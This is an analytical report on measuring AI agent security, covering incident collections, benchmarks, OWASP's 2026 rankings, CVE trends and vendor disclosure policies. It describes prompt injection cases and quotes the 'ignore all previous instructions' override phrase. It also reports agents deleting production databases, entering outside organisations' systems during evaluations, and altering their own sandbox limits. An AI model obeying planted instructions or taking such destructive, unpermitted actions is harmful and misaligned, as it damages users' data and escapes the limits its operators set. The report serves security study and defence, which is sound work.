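0.226 × W + 0.189 × F + 0.409 × D + 0.177 × R,

where W, F, D and R are the group's shares with realised harm among events in the wild, safety failures, responsible disclosures and research demonstrations. The weights are the four classes' shares of the 487 records.

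The standardised figures are 42% for assistants, 41% for approval-gated copilots, 34% for semi-autonomous systems and 45% for fully autonomous ones. The steep rise disappears, and semi-autonomous systems now have the lowest share.

These figures are too fragile to rank the groups. The 41% reported for approval-gated copilots is based on one attack in the wild and two safety failures. If all three involved harm and nothing else in the group did, the formula gives that figure by adding 0.226 for the attack and 0.189 for the safety failures. If the attack had failed, the result would be 19%.

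None of this shows that autonomy is safe. An agent that can act without approval can do things that an agent waiting for approval can't. Measuring the effect of autonomy would require comparing similar agents doing similar work with different amounts of freedom, and AIR has no such comparisons.

### Failures without an attacker

In April 2026 a coding agent at PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies, deleted the company's production database and its backups within seconds. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) describes a 30-hour outage in which customers lost reservations and records. Halamish and Tokarev report in *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (2026) that the agent was working on a routine task and that nobody had attacked or hijacked it.

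Not all of AIR's 92 safety failures resemble PocketOS. The agent or machine itself acted in 82 of them, but only 38 of those involve generative AI. That leaves 44, which is also the number of records about machines without generative AI. If "agent" means software built on a language model, it would be wrong to blame AI agents for more than half of the 92 accidents. Still, safety failures make up 34 of the 81 harmful records in the main analysis (42%).

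Two other collections also suggest that many harmful incidents have no attacker, though they differ on how many. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, collected incidents first reported from January 2025 to October 2026. They found no attacker in 62 of the 72 that caused harm in the wild (86%), and only 2 of the 72 were prompt injections. Halamish and Tokarev, writing for Cyera, verified 344 incidents relevant to businesses and concluded that an autonomous system directly caused harm, with no attacker involved, in 188 (55%). Cyera sells data security to companies, so its figure deserves more caution.

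Part of the gap between 42% and 86% comes from different definitions. AIR's class for events in the wild covers misuse, which can include attackers running their own agents. Wang and colleagues exclude incidents caused by an agent's malicious owner, and put another 10 attack campaigns from threat reports in a separate group. Adding those 10 to the 72 would lower their figure from 86% to 76% (62 of 82).

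The labels are fairly reliable on whether an incident had an attacker. Wang and colleagues had a language model relabel the 72 incidents without seeing the first labels, and the two sets of labels agreed on this for 66 of them. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.68 because most incidents had no attacker, so the two sets would often agree by chance. But even if the first labels missed an attacker in all six disputed incidents, 56 of the 72 would still have none.

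Reports of such failures can also blame the wrong party. Wang and colleagues checked 253 incidents against the most detailed source they could open for each. They corrected details in 76, usually a number, a date or a model's name, and found that the sources contradicted 2. One of the 2 came from a headline claiming that an AI agent had deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and attributed the deletion to human error.

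Counts of attacks must exclude these failures because no attacker used an entry point. PocketOS would have lost its database even if every email, web page and tool the agent could read had been trustworthy. The failures still show how much damage an agent's permissions allow, which also matters if an attacker takes control of the agent.

The boundary is hardest to see when an agent breaks into a system. In 2026, agents that AI laboratories were testing entered the systems of outside organisations. For those organisations this was an intrusion, but in the best-known case, at Hugging Face, Wang and colleagues note that no attacker directed the agents, which were carrying out their evaluation tasks. The AI Incident Database also has an entry on a spying campaign in which, according to Anthropic, a group linked to the Chinese state used the coding agent Claude Code. That campaign had an attacker,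 but the agent was the attacker's tool, and the attack surface was the victims' ordinary computers. Attacks by agents therefore need to be counted separately from attacks on them.

### What attack benchmarks leave out

Researchers often use a benchmark, a fixed set of tests run on many models, to estimate how vulnerable agents are. *InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark for indirect prompt injection. It pairs each of 17 user requests with each of 62 malicious instructions, which gives 1,054 tests. Every request makes the agent read something that outsiders can edit, such as a product review or a shared note. In one test, a user asks for reviews of a dentist, and one review contains an instruction to book an appointment. The attack succeeds if the agent makes the booking.

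An agent based on GPT-4 followed the malicious instruction in 24% of the tests in which it gave a valid response. The figure rose to 47% when Zhan and colleagues added a sentence telling the agent to ignore all previous instructions. AIR's share of harmful records is also 24%, but the match is a coincidence. The benchmark's figure is a true rate because Zhan and colleagues know how many times they tried, while AIR's is a share of published reports, and nobody knows how many agent runs produced those reports.

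Kumar and colleagues matched 434 of the benchmark's 1,054 tests to enterprise assistants, 434 to browser agents and 186 to coding agents, which are three of AIR's twelve kinds of system. The benchmark has no tests for the other nine, which include MCP servers, skills and memory stores. The matching is a matter of judgement, because every test runs in the same generic agent program. The benchmark could not have covered MCP servers, because it dates from March 2024, before the protocol existed.

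The more serious gap is that every test contains an attacker's instruction, so an agent could pass all 1,054 and still delete a production database while trying to fix a bug. To test for that, researchers would have to vary ordinary conditions, such as the agent's permissions, the state of the files it works on and what it can recover after a mistake.

Wang and colleagues rebuilt reported incidents offline and paired each rebuild with a control copy that lacks only the suspected cause. In their version of the Replit deletion, the project's software tests use the same database as the live site, so an agent that runs them to check its work wipes the live records. In the control, the tests use a temporary database. Agents based on five recent models wiped the records in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 control sessions.

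Over 48 rebuilds without an attacker, the five models caused harm in 20% to 31% of sessions. In 43 rebuilds where the agent met untrusted instructions, such as a prompt injection, they did so in 0% to 28%. Every model caused harm more often without an attacker, though the rates for DeepSeek-V4-Flash were close, at 29% without and 28% with untrusted instructions.

Accidents are not always the greater danger. Rebuilds with malicious or altered components, such as a hostile skill or MCP server, were worse than either, at 49% to 73%. The rebuilds are a selection of publicised incidents and were run mostly in a simple agent program that Wang and colleagues wrote. They also ran ten of the rebuilds involving destructive actions in two commercial coding agents, Codex CLI and Claude Code. Both agents deleted the user's files every time in one rebuild but caused no harm in the other nine. In the Replit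 rebuild, both stopped to ask for permission.

### Why the yearly counts are not a trend

AIR's records run from 2022 to 2026, but Kumar and colleagues advise against reading the yearly totals as a trend. Each event is listed under the year it became public, which may be long after it happened, and some dates are less precise than others. The 2026 total stops on 5 September. Multiplying it by about 1.5 would give a full-year estimate only if reports arrived evenly, and Rehberger's August reports show that they don't.

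Even complete years would be hard to compare because, as Kumar and colleagues point out, media attention, regulation, the use of agents and researchers' tools all change over time. If more people used agents, there would be more accidents even at the same level of risk, and better tools would help researchers find more flaws in the same products. Kumar and colleagues also searched in English, so their catalogue could miss growth elsewhere. They can't say how much because they didn't record each event's language or country.

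In Wang and colleagues' collection, the yearly total overstates the growth in attacks because most of the additional incidents had no attacker. Eligible incidents, which include demonstrations and vendors' own evaluations, rose from 63 in 2025 to 136 in the first ten months of 2026. Incidents without an attacker rose from 13 to 77, accounting for 64 of the 73 additional incidents, while those with an attacker rose only from 50 to 59. If incidents with an attacker continued at the same pace for the last two months of 2026, they would reach about 71, a rise of 42% in a year.

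The sixfold rise in failures without an attacker may also partly reflect what vendors chose to publish. Wang and colleagues count 30 incidents from vendors' own evaluations and label none of them as caused by an injected instruction or a malicious component. Such incidents usually become public only if the vendor discloses them.

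## Why do experts rank prompt injection first when incident counts do not?

Only 2 of Wang and colleagues' 72 harmful incidents in the wild were prompt injections. But security practitioners have put prompt injection first in all three editions of OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications, a list of risks to software built on large language models (LLMs) that is separate from OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications. The list has no legal force, but Respan (2026), which sells security tests for AI agents, notes that auditors and corporate buyers treat OWASP's guidance as a baseline.

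OWASP (2026) published the latest edition of its top ten in August. For the first time, the project's leaders checked the practitioners' votes against incident data. Prompt injection would not have made the list on the incident data alone.

### How OWASP combined votes and incidents

The project's leaders collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. They built classifiers, programs that assign each record to a type of risk. Steve Wilson, who founded the project, told the software-security company ReversingLabs that 6,639 of the records (86%) had enough detail to sort.

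OWASP calls these records incidents, but the corpus mixes vulnerabilities with reports of harm. The new corpus comes from public sources, which avoids an older problem with OWASP lists. Miessler, who has led an OWASP project, complains that security companies submit data skewed towards the flaws they specialise in.

The final ranking weighted the vote at 75% and the incidents at 25%. Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) quotes the leaders as explaining that "one noisy year of data does not get to overturn the judgment" of practitioners. They thought 25% was enough for incidents to move a risk up or down a tier if they disagreed sharply with the vote.

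An invented example shows what these weights can do. Suppose each risk gets a score out of 100 from the voters and another from the incident record, and its final score is

0.75 × vote + 0.25 × incidents.

| Invented risk | Vote | Incidents | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 5 | 72.5 |
| B | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| C | 60 | 30 | 52.5 |
| D | 30 | 90 | 45 |
| E | 45 | 20 | 38.75 |

Risk D comes last in the vote but finishes ahead of E, because it trails E by 15 points in the vote and leads by 70 on incidents. A risk that trails another in the vote can overtake it only if its lead on incidents is more than three times that deficit. Incidents therefore cannot overturn a lead of more than 33⅓ points in the vote.

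Risk A stays first even though it comes last on incidents, but its position depends on the weights. If the vote had counted for 70% and the incidents for 30%, B would have come first by 70 points to 68.

### What moved

| Risk | 2025 | 2026 | Votes and incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | First in the vote, outside the top ten on incidents |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 2 | Close agreement |
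| Excessive agency | 6 | 3 | Agreement |
| Unbounded consumption | 10 | 6 | Voters drove the rise |
| Misinformation | 9 | 7 | Near the bottom in the vote, near the top on incidents |
| Improper output handling | 5 | 10 | Fell although OWASP widened its definition |

The other four risks on the list each fell by one place. Excessive agency means an AI system has more tools, permissions or freedom than it needs, so a bad output can lead to a damaging action. Unbounded consumption covers attacks that run up huge computing bills. Misinformation is wrong output that a person or another program trusts. Improper output handling means software passes on a model's output without checking it.

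Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, Respan and Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) all report that raw incident counts would have put prompt injection outside the top ten, but none of them gives its exact place. Even eleventh place would rule out the simplest way of combining the two rankings, which is to average them. Prompt injection would have scored at least

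0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5,

and a risk that came second on both measures would have beaten it with a score of 2. Sensitive information disclosure, which finished second overall with votes and incidents in close agreement, probably came near that. OWASP therefore probably combined scores or tiers, and prompt injection probably had a large lead in the vote. Its first place is a finding about what practitioners think, with almost no support from the incident data.

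The changes in rank since 2025 are also weak evidence that the risks themselves changed, because OWASP changed its method at the same time. Misinformation could have risen just because OWASP started counting incidents. Ranks are also relative, which makes a fall hard to interpret. Advait Patel, the creator of another OWASP project, told ReversingLabs that improper output handling fell because everything above it had become more urgent. All five risks that ranked below it in 2025 did overtake it, but the same would have happened if practitioners had only become less worried about output handling.

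Excessive agency's rise from sixth to third has more support. In an OWASP press release (2026), Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity says that expert opinion and incident data align most clearly on this risk. However, the higher rank doesn't show that such incidents increased.

### The defence effect

OWASP's leaders attribute the low count of prompt injections to a "defense effect". Infosecurity Magazine quotes them as saying, "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". As in AIR, failed attacks rarely become public, so the count could be low even if attackers tried every day.

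Invicti, which sells security testing, goes further and takes the low count to mean that the defences are working. The count can't show that on its own, because an attack has to get through several stages before it appears as a prompt injection in the data. Suppose attackers make 100,000 attempts and 1% succeed. If 5% of the successes become public, and a classifier labels a fifth of those as prompt injection, the result is

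100,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 10 records.

Better defences that halved the success rate would reduce this count to 5, but so would halving the number of attempts, the share that become public or the share that get the right label. OWASP's corpus gives only the product of these four factors, so it can't show whether better defences lowered the count.

The defence effect is a plausible explanation for attacks that cause harm, but a less convincing one for vulnerability databases. Researchers can report a flaw that no criminal has used, as with EchoLeak, so intense interest in prompt injection should lead to more reports of such flaws. The defence effect also doesn't explain why it would apply so strongly to prompt injection. Companies work hard to prevent data leaks too, yet sensitive information disclosure ranks high on incidents.

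In its new edition, OWASP tells developers to assume that the model will be fooled, and Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers' techniques are improving faster than models' ability to detect them. If so, most of the protection must come from limits on what a fooled model can do. But excessive agency also ranks high in the incident record, which suggests that many systems lack those limits.

OWASP's account also risks making the ranking impossible to disprove, because many recorded injections would show that prompt injection is dangerous, and few would still count as evidence that teams are holding back a danger. Only data on failed attacks can test whether defences are keeping the count low.

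### Gaps in the databases and the labels

Vulnerability databases suit flaws in a particular product, such as a mail tool that runs code when it receives a crafted message. Prompt injection is a weakness that all language models share to some degree, and no patch removes it. A thousand companies could run agents that follow planted instructions without each one getting a database entry. The records are incomplete even for ordinary flaws. In *SQLi Disclosures and the Last Five Years (Transparent Statistics)*, Jericho (2015) criticised an article about a surge in SQL injection because its data came from CVE, which doesn't promise to cover every published flaw.

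If the harm database resembles the AI Incident Database, it will leave out most injections that researchers have demonstrated but criminals have not used. Both kinds of source can therefore miss prompt injections. Misinformation is rarely a product flaw but often hurts someone, so its high rank presumably comes mostly from the harm database. If OWASP had taken a larger share of its records from that database, misinformation would probably have ranked even higher.

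Incident databases could contain prompt injections but record them under other labels. DCOD's *OWASP Top 10 LLM 2026* (2026), a summary in French, describes how OWASP arranges its ten risks in three rings. The outer ring holds the ways in, including prompt injection. The middle ring holds weaknesses that carry an attack further, including excessive agency, and the centre holds the final impacts, including sensitive information disclosure. One attack can involve all three. When an email agent obeys a planted instruction and forwards tax documents to a stranger, the way in is prompt injection, the agent's unneeded permission to send mail is excessive agency, and the loss of the documents is disclosure.

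A classifier that assigns only one label may file a prompt injection under disclosure, because the news report it reads may cover the stolen documents in much more detail than the email that carried the injection. Respan explains that excessive agency applies whatever made the model misbehave, so any injection that leads to a harmful action can also be filed under that label. Suppose 30 of 100 incidents began with injected text, but a classifier files 15 of them under disclosure, 12 under excessive agency and 3 under prompt injection. A count by label would then show a tenth of the true number.

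*なぜ今、OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026を読むべきか 第2回* (2026), a column from the Japanese IT company NTTデータ先端技術, quotes an example from OWASP's prompt injection entry that would be easy to misclassify. An attacker writes instructions into a support ticket or issue tracker, which almost anyone can do. An employee's AI system reads them and uses the employee's greater privileges to copy private code or the contents of a database. The company would probably notice missing data or a strange database query first. If the logs don't include the text that the model read, investigators might never find the instructions.

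Clean public cases may be rare for this reason even where attacks succeed. Some of the missing cases might be among the 1,075 records that OWASP's classifiers could not sort. These records make up 14% of the corpus, while ten equally common risks would have 10% each. If all the unsorted records were prompt injections, which is very unlikely, prompt injection would move well up the incident ranking.

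Finally, the voters may have judged something other than incident frequency. Mend.io's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, another security vendor's commentary, argues that practitioners think mainly about attackers, while the incident record also includes accidental failures. Patel similarly argues that the vote reflects people's worries, while the data shows what has gone wrong. Someone could reasonably rank prompt injection first because of the damage it might do next year, even knowing that it had caused few incidents so far. Mend.io also claims that accidents are the most expensive failures, but this doesn't follow from the data, because OWASP ranked the risks by number of incidents, not by their cost.

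### Telling the explanations apart

OWASP could test the labelling explanation with the records it already has. Two people could independently relabel a random sample of a few hundred, recording separately how each incident started and what resulted. If many of the records filed under disclosure or excessive agency started with injected text, labelling would explain much of the gap. The reviewers would also need an "unknown" label for how an incident started, and if most records received it, the sample could neither support nor rule out the explanation.

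Ranking the risks separately in each database would also help explain the gap. Defences should reduce the number of successful attacks in the harm database, but they would not clearly explain a low rank in the vulnerability databases. If prompt injection ranked low only in the vulnerability databases, the more likely cause would be their focus on flaws in particular products.

To test the defence effect, companies would have to log how many planted instructions reached their deployed agents, how many the agents followed and how many of those caused harm. They could then compare well-defended and poorly defended agents that read similar material. If OWASP is right, both groups should face many attempts, with far more successes in the poorly defended group. If both groups faced few attempts, the low count would mostly mean that attackers prefer other methods. If successes were common but the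 companies had published almost none of them, underreporting would explain the low count.

Until someone collects such data, the labelling explanation has the most direct support, because OWASP's own categories overlap in the way it requires. It may not be the largest cause, and several of the explanations could be true at once.

### Six of ten agentic categories

OWASP's report on agents, *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance*, came out in June 2026, two months before the LLM list. According to Help Net Security, it maps prompt injection to six of the ten categories in the Top 10 for Agentic Applications. This fits the idea that injection is an entry point for many kinds of incident. Prompt injection has its own category in the LLM list, with few recorded incidents, but the agentic list has no such category, so counting incidents by agentic category can't give a total for it.

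The mapping counts a category towards the six whether prompt injection is behind nearly all of its incidents or just one, so it doesn't show that injection causes 60% of agent incidents. Nor does it support Help Net Security's headline that prompt injection "still drives most agentic AI security failures in production". Several of the cases in the article began in other ways, including the LiteLLM compromise, the Replit deletion and a malicious MCP server whose author had added a line of code that leaked data.

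The division between OWASP's two lists makes incidents even harder to classify. OWASP's leaders intend the LLM list for models that are one component of an application, and the agentic list for models that act through tools and remember earlier sessions. But the LLM list includes excessive agency, and its prompt injection entry now covers attacks that make agents act. Respan notes that many real incidents are on the boundary between the two lists, and OWASP advises developers to read both. The same attack on an email agent could therefore be counted as prompt injection in one tally, excessive agency in another and goal hijack in a third.

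## What do counts of published software flaws show?

OWASP took part of its incident data from public vulnerability databases, which security vendors also use to argue that agents are becoming more dangerous. Infosecurity Magazine reports one of the steepest rises, from the AI security vendor Reco, which found an average of fewer than 5 new flaws a month in agents and language-model tools during 2023 and 2024, and about 29 a month since January 2025. A flaw enters this count only after someone has found it, reported it and obtained a CVE for it, so the count can rise even if the software hasn't become less secure.

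### How a flaw gets a CVE and a score

Suppose a researcher finds that a crafted message makes an email agent's mail tool run code. She would normally report this privately to the tool's maker. If the maker agrees that the behavior is a flaw, it prepares a fix and publishes a security advisory. On GitHub, which hosts many open-source agents, a project's maintainers write its advisories and decide whether to publish them.

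CVE identifiers come from numbering authorities, organisations that the CVE programme allows to assign them for certain products. Microsoft and Google do this for their own software, and GitHub does it for open-source maintainers who ask. If no authority covers the product, a researcher can apply to MITRE, which runs the programme with US government funding. Some advisories never get a CVE, so counts of advisories and CVEs can differ for the same product.

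The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adds each CVE to its National Vulnerability Database (NVD). Its analysts may then record the affected products, the type of weakness and a severity score from 0 to 10. The numbering authority may also supply a score, and the two scores sometimes differ.

The usual scoring system is CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. In version 3.1, if a flaw affects only the component that contains it, the score is the sum of two parts, capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place:

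impact = 6.42 × (1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A))

exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

C, I and A stand for the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, and each is 0.56 if the loss is severe. AV is 0.85 if the attacker can attack over a network, AC is 0.77 if the attack is simple, and PR is 0.85 if the attacker needs no account. UI is 0.85 if the victim doesn't have to do anything and 0.62 otherwise.

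If the flaw in the mail tool gives an attacker full control without any action by the victim, the score is 5.87 + 3.89, which rounds up to 9.8 and is labelled "critical", as are all scores of 9.0 and above. If the scorer decides that the victim has to take part, the score falls to 8.8, which is labelled "high". With an agent, that decision can be difficult because the user asked for a summary of unread mail but never opened the attacker's message or clicked on anything. Two careful scorers could therefore disagree about whether to count the flaw as a critical vulnerability.

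NIST has also fallen behind in analysing CVEs. It cut back this work in early 2024, which created a backlog that was still growing a year later. The CVEs awaiting analysis are in the database, but a search by product, weakness or severity can miss them. A count for recent months may therefore be too low at first and rise as analysts fill in the details.

### Reco's two averages

Reco counted 637 CVEs, of which 525 came out in the most recent 18 months. The other 112 came out in the two years before that, so the monthly averages are

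525 / 18 ≈ 29.2 and 112 / 24 ≈ 4.7.

This calculation relies on SC Media, which reports that the 637 flaws go back to 2023. Reco's *The Data Behind the Agent Governance Gap* (2026) dates them all to the period since January 2025. SC Media's dates are probably right, because 637 flaws over those 18 months would average about 35 a month, not 29.

The second average is about six times the first, but two averages can't show how the number changed from month to month. The table gives three invented series, each with about 112 CVEs in 2023–24 and 525 from January 2025 to June 2026.

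| Invented pattern | January 2023 | December 2024 | January 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sudden step | 4.7 | 4.7 | 29.2 | 29.2 |
| Steady exponential growth | 1.4 | 11 | 12 | 57 |
| A burst that fades | 4.7 | 4.7 | 50 | 8.3 |

In the second series, the monthly number doubles every 7.6 months. If that growth continued for another year, the series would add about 1,300 CVEs, compared with 350 for the first. In the third, new CVEs would almost have stopped. Reco's summary and the press coverage give only the averages, which fit all three series. The monthly counts would show which is closest to what happened.

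At least 111 of the 525 recent CVEs (21%) have critical scores, which is about one critical flaw every five days. This count can't confirm Reco's warning that flaws are appearing faster than companies can patch them, because a company has to patch only the products it uses, and one update may fix several flaws.

### A yearly series from another vendor

A longer series comes from TrendAI, part of the security company Trend Micro. For *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues searched 330,239 CVEs by keyword and had a language model check the matches. They found 6,086 that affected AI systems between 2018 and 2025.

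| CVEs | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All software | 40,844 | 48,164 | +18% |
| All AI | 1,583 | 2,130 | +35% |
| Language-model tools and applications | 419 | 756 | +80% |
| Agentic AI | 74 | 263 | +255% |

The categories overlap, so the last two rows can't be added together. More than half of the 6,086 CVEs concern graphics processors and other AI hardware, and most of these are memory errors in drivers and similar code. The total for all AI is therefore a poor measure of flaws in agents.

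The agentic category's share of all CVEs tripled, from 0.18% to 0.55%, so a general rise in reporting can't explain its growth. But agents also became more common. If there were three times as many agent products in 2025, each could have had about the same number of published flaws as before.

Growth in AI CVEs as a whole slowed in 2025, according to figures from Girnus and colleagues, although they describe the year as one of "sustained acceleration". The yearly total rose by 891 (129%) in 2024, from 692 to 1,583, and by 547 (35%) in 2025. The number of high and critical CVEs grew by 162% in 2024 and 32% in 2025.

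The totals depend heavily on the choice of products. Girnus and colleagues count 419 CVEs for language-model tools in 2024 alone, nearly four times Reco's total for agents and language-model tools across 2023 and 2024. Some of Girnus and colleagues' labels are also doubtful. They count 102 CVEs for Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers, 95 of them in 2025 and none in 2024. The other 7 would have to date from before 2024, when the protocol did not yet exist.

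Severity is even less certain, because 2,829 of the 6,086 CVEs (46%) have no score in the data from Girnus and colleagues. The NVD backlog may explain some of the missing scores. Other CVEs may have a score only in a newer version of CVSS, since the data uses version 3. Of the scored CVEs, 49% are high or critical. The share across all 6,086 could be from 26%, if none of the unscored flaws were that severe, to 73%, if all of them were.

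### Why some projects have more advisories

OWASP's June 2026 report on agents counts security advisories by project. Help Net Security lists the five highest totals among the 53 projects OWASP tracks: 57 for the workflow platform n8n, 22 for Claude Code, 15 for AutoGPT, 13 for Dify and 11 for Roo-Code.

Only two of the five projects, Claude Code and Roo-Code, are mainly coding agents, although Help Net Security presents these totals as evidence that coding agents are the centre of the problem. The two have 33 of the 118 advisories (28%), while coding agents make up 28 of the 53 projects (53%). The remaining projects might change this balance, but among the top five, n8n stands out with nearly half of the advisories.

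A project can have many advisories because its code is weak, because it is popular and so more people examine it, or because its maintainers look hard for flaws and publish what they find. Google's audits of TensorFlow, a machine learning library, show how large this last effect can be. AI CVEs rose from 194 in 2020 to 539 in 2021, a spike that Girnus and colleagues call "artificial" because one vendor's audit caused it. The audit probably made TensorFlow safer, since it let Google fix the flaws.

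Competitions have a similar effect. In 2025 the hacking contest Pwn2Own Berlin added a category for AI infrastructure, and Girnus and colleagues expect more CVEs because new categories have led to a surge of reports before. Trend Micro's bug-buying programme runs the contest, so the company helps to produce the growth it measures. Girnus and colleagues also take the shift from infrastructure flaws to application flaws as a sign of where attackers are going. But a flaw can receive a CVE without being attacked, so the shift may only show where researchers are looking.

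CVE counts are difficult to adjust for popularity. Cyber Security News reports that the coding agent Cline has 11 published CVEs and about 62,000 stars on GitHub. A star is a bookmark that people can add without running the program, so CVEs per star would not be a rate per user. Shared code also complicates comparisons between projects. Roo-Code began as a copy of Cline's code, so one inherited flaw could lead to an advisory in each project.

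A low total doesn't necessarily mean a product is secure, either. Seven of the projects that OWASP tracks release updates at least daily, and one, trycua/cua, averaged a release every eight hours. Maintainers who work at that pace could fix a flaw in the next update and never write an advisory. A fairer comparison would have the same testers spend the same number of hours on each product and count every flaw they found, whether or not the maintainers published it.

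### Ordinary flaws and flaws that need a model

Many of the flaws in AI products are familiar from other software. Girnus and colleagues had data on the type of weakness for 664 of their 6,086 CVEs. Cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a web page to run their code in a visitor's browser, was the most common type, with 62 CVEs. Next came code injection with 45, unsafe loading of stored data with 38 and injection of operating-system commands with 35. The ten most common types are all older than language models, and prompt injection is not among them. However, the 664 CVEs are only 11% of the total and may not be typical of the rest.

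One way to separate the two kinds is to ask whether the attack would still work if an ordinary program replaced the model. A mail tool that runs any command hidden in a message's subject line would do so whatever program called it, so its maker can repair the tool for every model at once. But if a planted instruction makes the model direct a correctly working tool to forward the user's tax documents, the tool has no faulty code to repair. EchoLeak depended on a model in this way.

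Many agent flaws combine an ordinary software error with a weakness specific to agents. Help Net Security describes a flaw in OpenAI's Codex CLI, CVE-2025-59532, in which the agent's output could change the limits of its sandbox, the restricted area where its commands run. Letting an untrusted program set its own limits is an ordinary design error, and OpenAI could fix it in ordinary code. The error matters more in an agent because a stranger's text can influence the agent's output. In the coding tool Cursor, CVE-2026-22708 let an attacker alter the environment in which approved commands ran, so that a harmless command such as "git branch" could carry out an attack. The list of approved commands made this easier because the agent ran them without asking for permission.

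The weakness type recorded in a database describes the programmer's mistake, not how an attacker reaches it. More than 60% of the MCP server flaws that Girnus and colleagues classified involve injected commands or code. Some of these might require a prompt injection and others only a network connection, but both would have the same label. A rise in agent CVEs could therefore consist largely of long-known kinds of programming mistakes in new products. To measure the growth of flaws that depend on a model, someone would have to read the individual reports and record how each attack begins.

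### Flaws that never get a number

A researcher who finds a flaw may have nowhere to send it. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 96 (36%) had no public channel for reports. Another 40% ran bug bounties, which pay for valid reports, and 16% accepted reports under a published policy without paying. The remaining 8% offered little more than a contact address. Among companies selling data-science and machine-learning platforms, 68% had no channel, compared with 8% of model providers.

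Even where a reporting channel exists, the vendor decides what counts as a flaw. Only 48 of the 264 vendors mentioned AI vulnerabilities. Their policies almost always accepted reports of unauthorised access to data, but differed on attacks that work through the model.

| Type of report | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
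| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

Piao and colleagues give a 71% acceptance rate for reports of prompt injection, but this covers only the 14 policies that took a position, 10 of which accepted them. At most 10 of the 264 vendors, or 4%, explicitly invited such reports. Other vendors might accept one under a general rule, for example if the injection exposed another customer's data.

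Some exclusions are sensible. Google rejects jailbreaks partly because they affect only the user's own session. Eight vendors exclude reports that don't demonstrate a real impact, which would not exclude a prompt injection that steals documents. Other exclusions are a bigger problem for counting agent flaws. Five vendors exclude behaviour that researchers can't reproduce reliably, although an injection that works only occasionally can still help an attacker who keeps trying. OpenAI excludes some problems because they "cannot be fixed directly". A vendor that applied this reason to prompt injection would leave out the weakness that most clearly separates agents from other software.

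Changes in these policies can raise the count of published flaws. Piao and colleagues found that seven companies changed how they handled AI flaws in 2023, and at least twenty did so in 2024. In fifteen of the 2024 changes, a vendor began to cover AI vulnerabilities. Reco's higher average begins in January 2025, just after this expansion. Some of the increase may therefore come from reports that vendors would previously have turned away, but nobody has shown how many of the 525 CVEs came from companies that had changed their policies.

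The dates in this history may not all be reliable. Piao and colleagues report that Asana, which makes work-management software, accepted prompt injection reports in June 2020, two years before Willison coined the term. Either Asana's policy used other words at the time or the date is wrong.

The rules for cloud services have changed too. Vendors traditionally assigned CVEs to flaws in products that customers install, so customers would know what to update. Microsoft repairs Copilot on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install after EchoLeak. The flaw has a CVE because Microsoft had decided in 2024 to assign them to critical flaws in its cloud services even when customers don't need to act. The same flaw in another company's online assistant might not have been recorded in the database.

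Many incidents don't involve the kind of flaw a CVE describes. According to SC Media's *AI-driven attacks target governments, cloud agents, supply chains*, many of the risks in OWASP's round-up of AI incidents and exploits for 1 January to 11 April 2026 came from bad settings, excessive permissions and design flaws rather than ordinary software bugs. In one case, researchers showed that an agent on Google's Vertex AI platform could use its default permissions to extract credentials and reach other cloud resources. In another, attackers used Claude and ChatGPT to help break into Mexican government agencies, exposing about 150 GB of tax and voter data. The chatbots were the attackers' tools, as Claude Code was in the spying campaign, so the break-in didn't require a flaw in them. The round-up also covers the breach at Mercor, which began with stolen credentials rather than a mistake in LiteLLM's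 code.

The round-ups therefore include cases that a vulnerability database would miss, but they can't replace it as a measure of growth. OWASP says they are not exhaustive, and they cover periods of different lengths. One edition covers January and February 2025, and the next covers March to June. The edition that ends on 11 April 2026 overlaps by eleven days with the following one, which has six "selected" cases. The types of entry also vary. OWASP's (2025) list for March to June includes a deepfake voice scam and Sony Music's removal of deepfake songs, neither of which needs an agent, as well as a numbered flaw in Nvidia's software for running language models.

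## How soon are new kinds of tool access attacked?

Yearly totals of flaws and incidents mix products of every age. Another way to measure the growth of attack surfaces is to follow one interface from its launch and time how long attacks take to appear. There are three delays to time, all counted from the day the interface became public:

- the delay to the first public demonstration of an attack
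- the delay to the first CVE
- the delay to the first malicious use in the wild.

The table lists the earliest known case for each interface, with the delay in months (days divided by 30.44) in brackets. An earlier case may have gone unnoticed, so each delay is an upper bound.

| Interface | Launch | Demonstration | CVE | Malicious use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web-reading chatbot (Bing Chat) | Feb 2023 | Mar 2023 (1) | Unknown | Unknown |
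| ChatGPT plugins | Mar 2023 | May 2023 (2) | Unknown | Unknown |
| Google Bard with email and files | Sep 2023 | Nov 2023 (2) | Unknown | Unknown |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Nov 2023 | Aug 2024 (9) | Jun 2025 (19) | Unknown |
| MCP | 25 Nov 2024 | 1 Apr 2025 (4.2) | 28 May 2025 (6.0) | 17 Sep 2025 (9.7) |
| Agent2Agent protocol | Apr 2025 | Apr 2025 (0) | Unknown | Unknown |
| AI browser (Perplexity's Comet) | Jul 2025 | Aug 2025 (1) | Unknown | Unknown |
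| Agent skills | Oct 2025 | Oct 2025 (0) | Unknown | Feb 2026 (4) |

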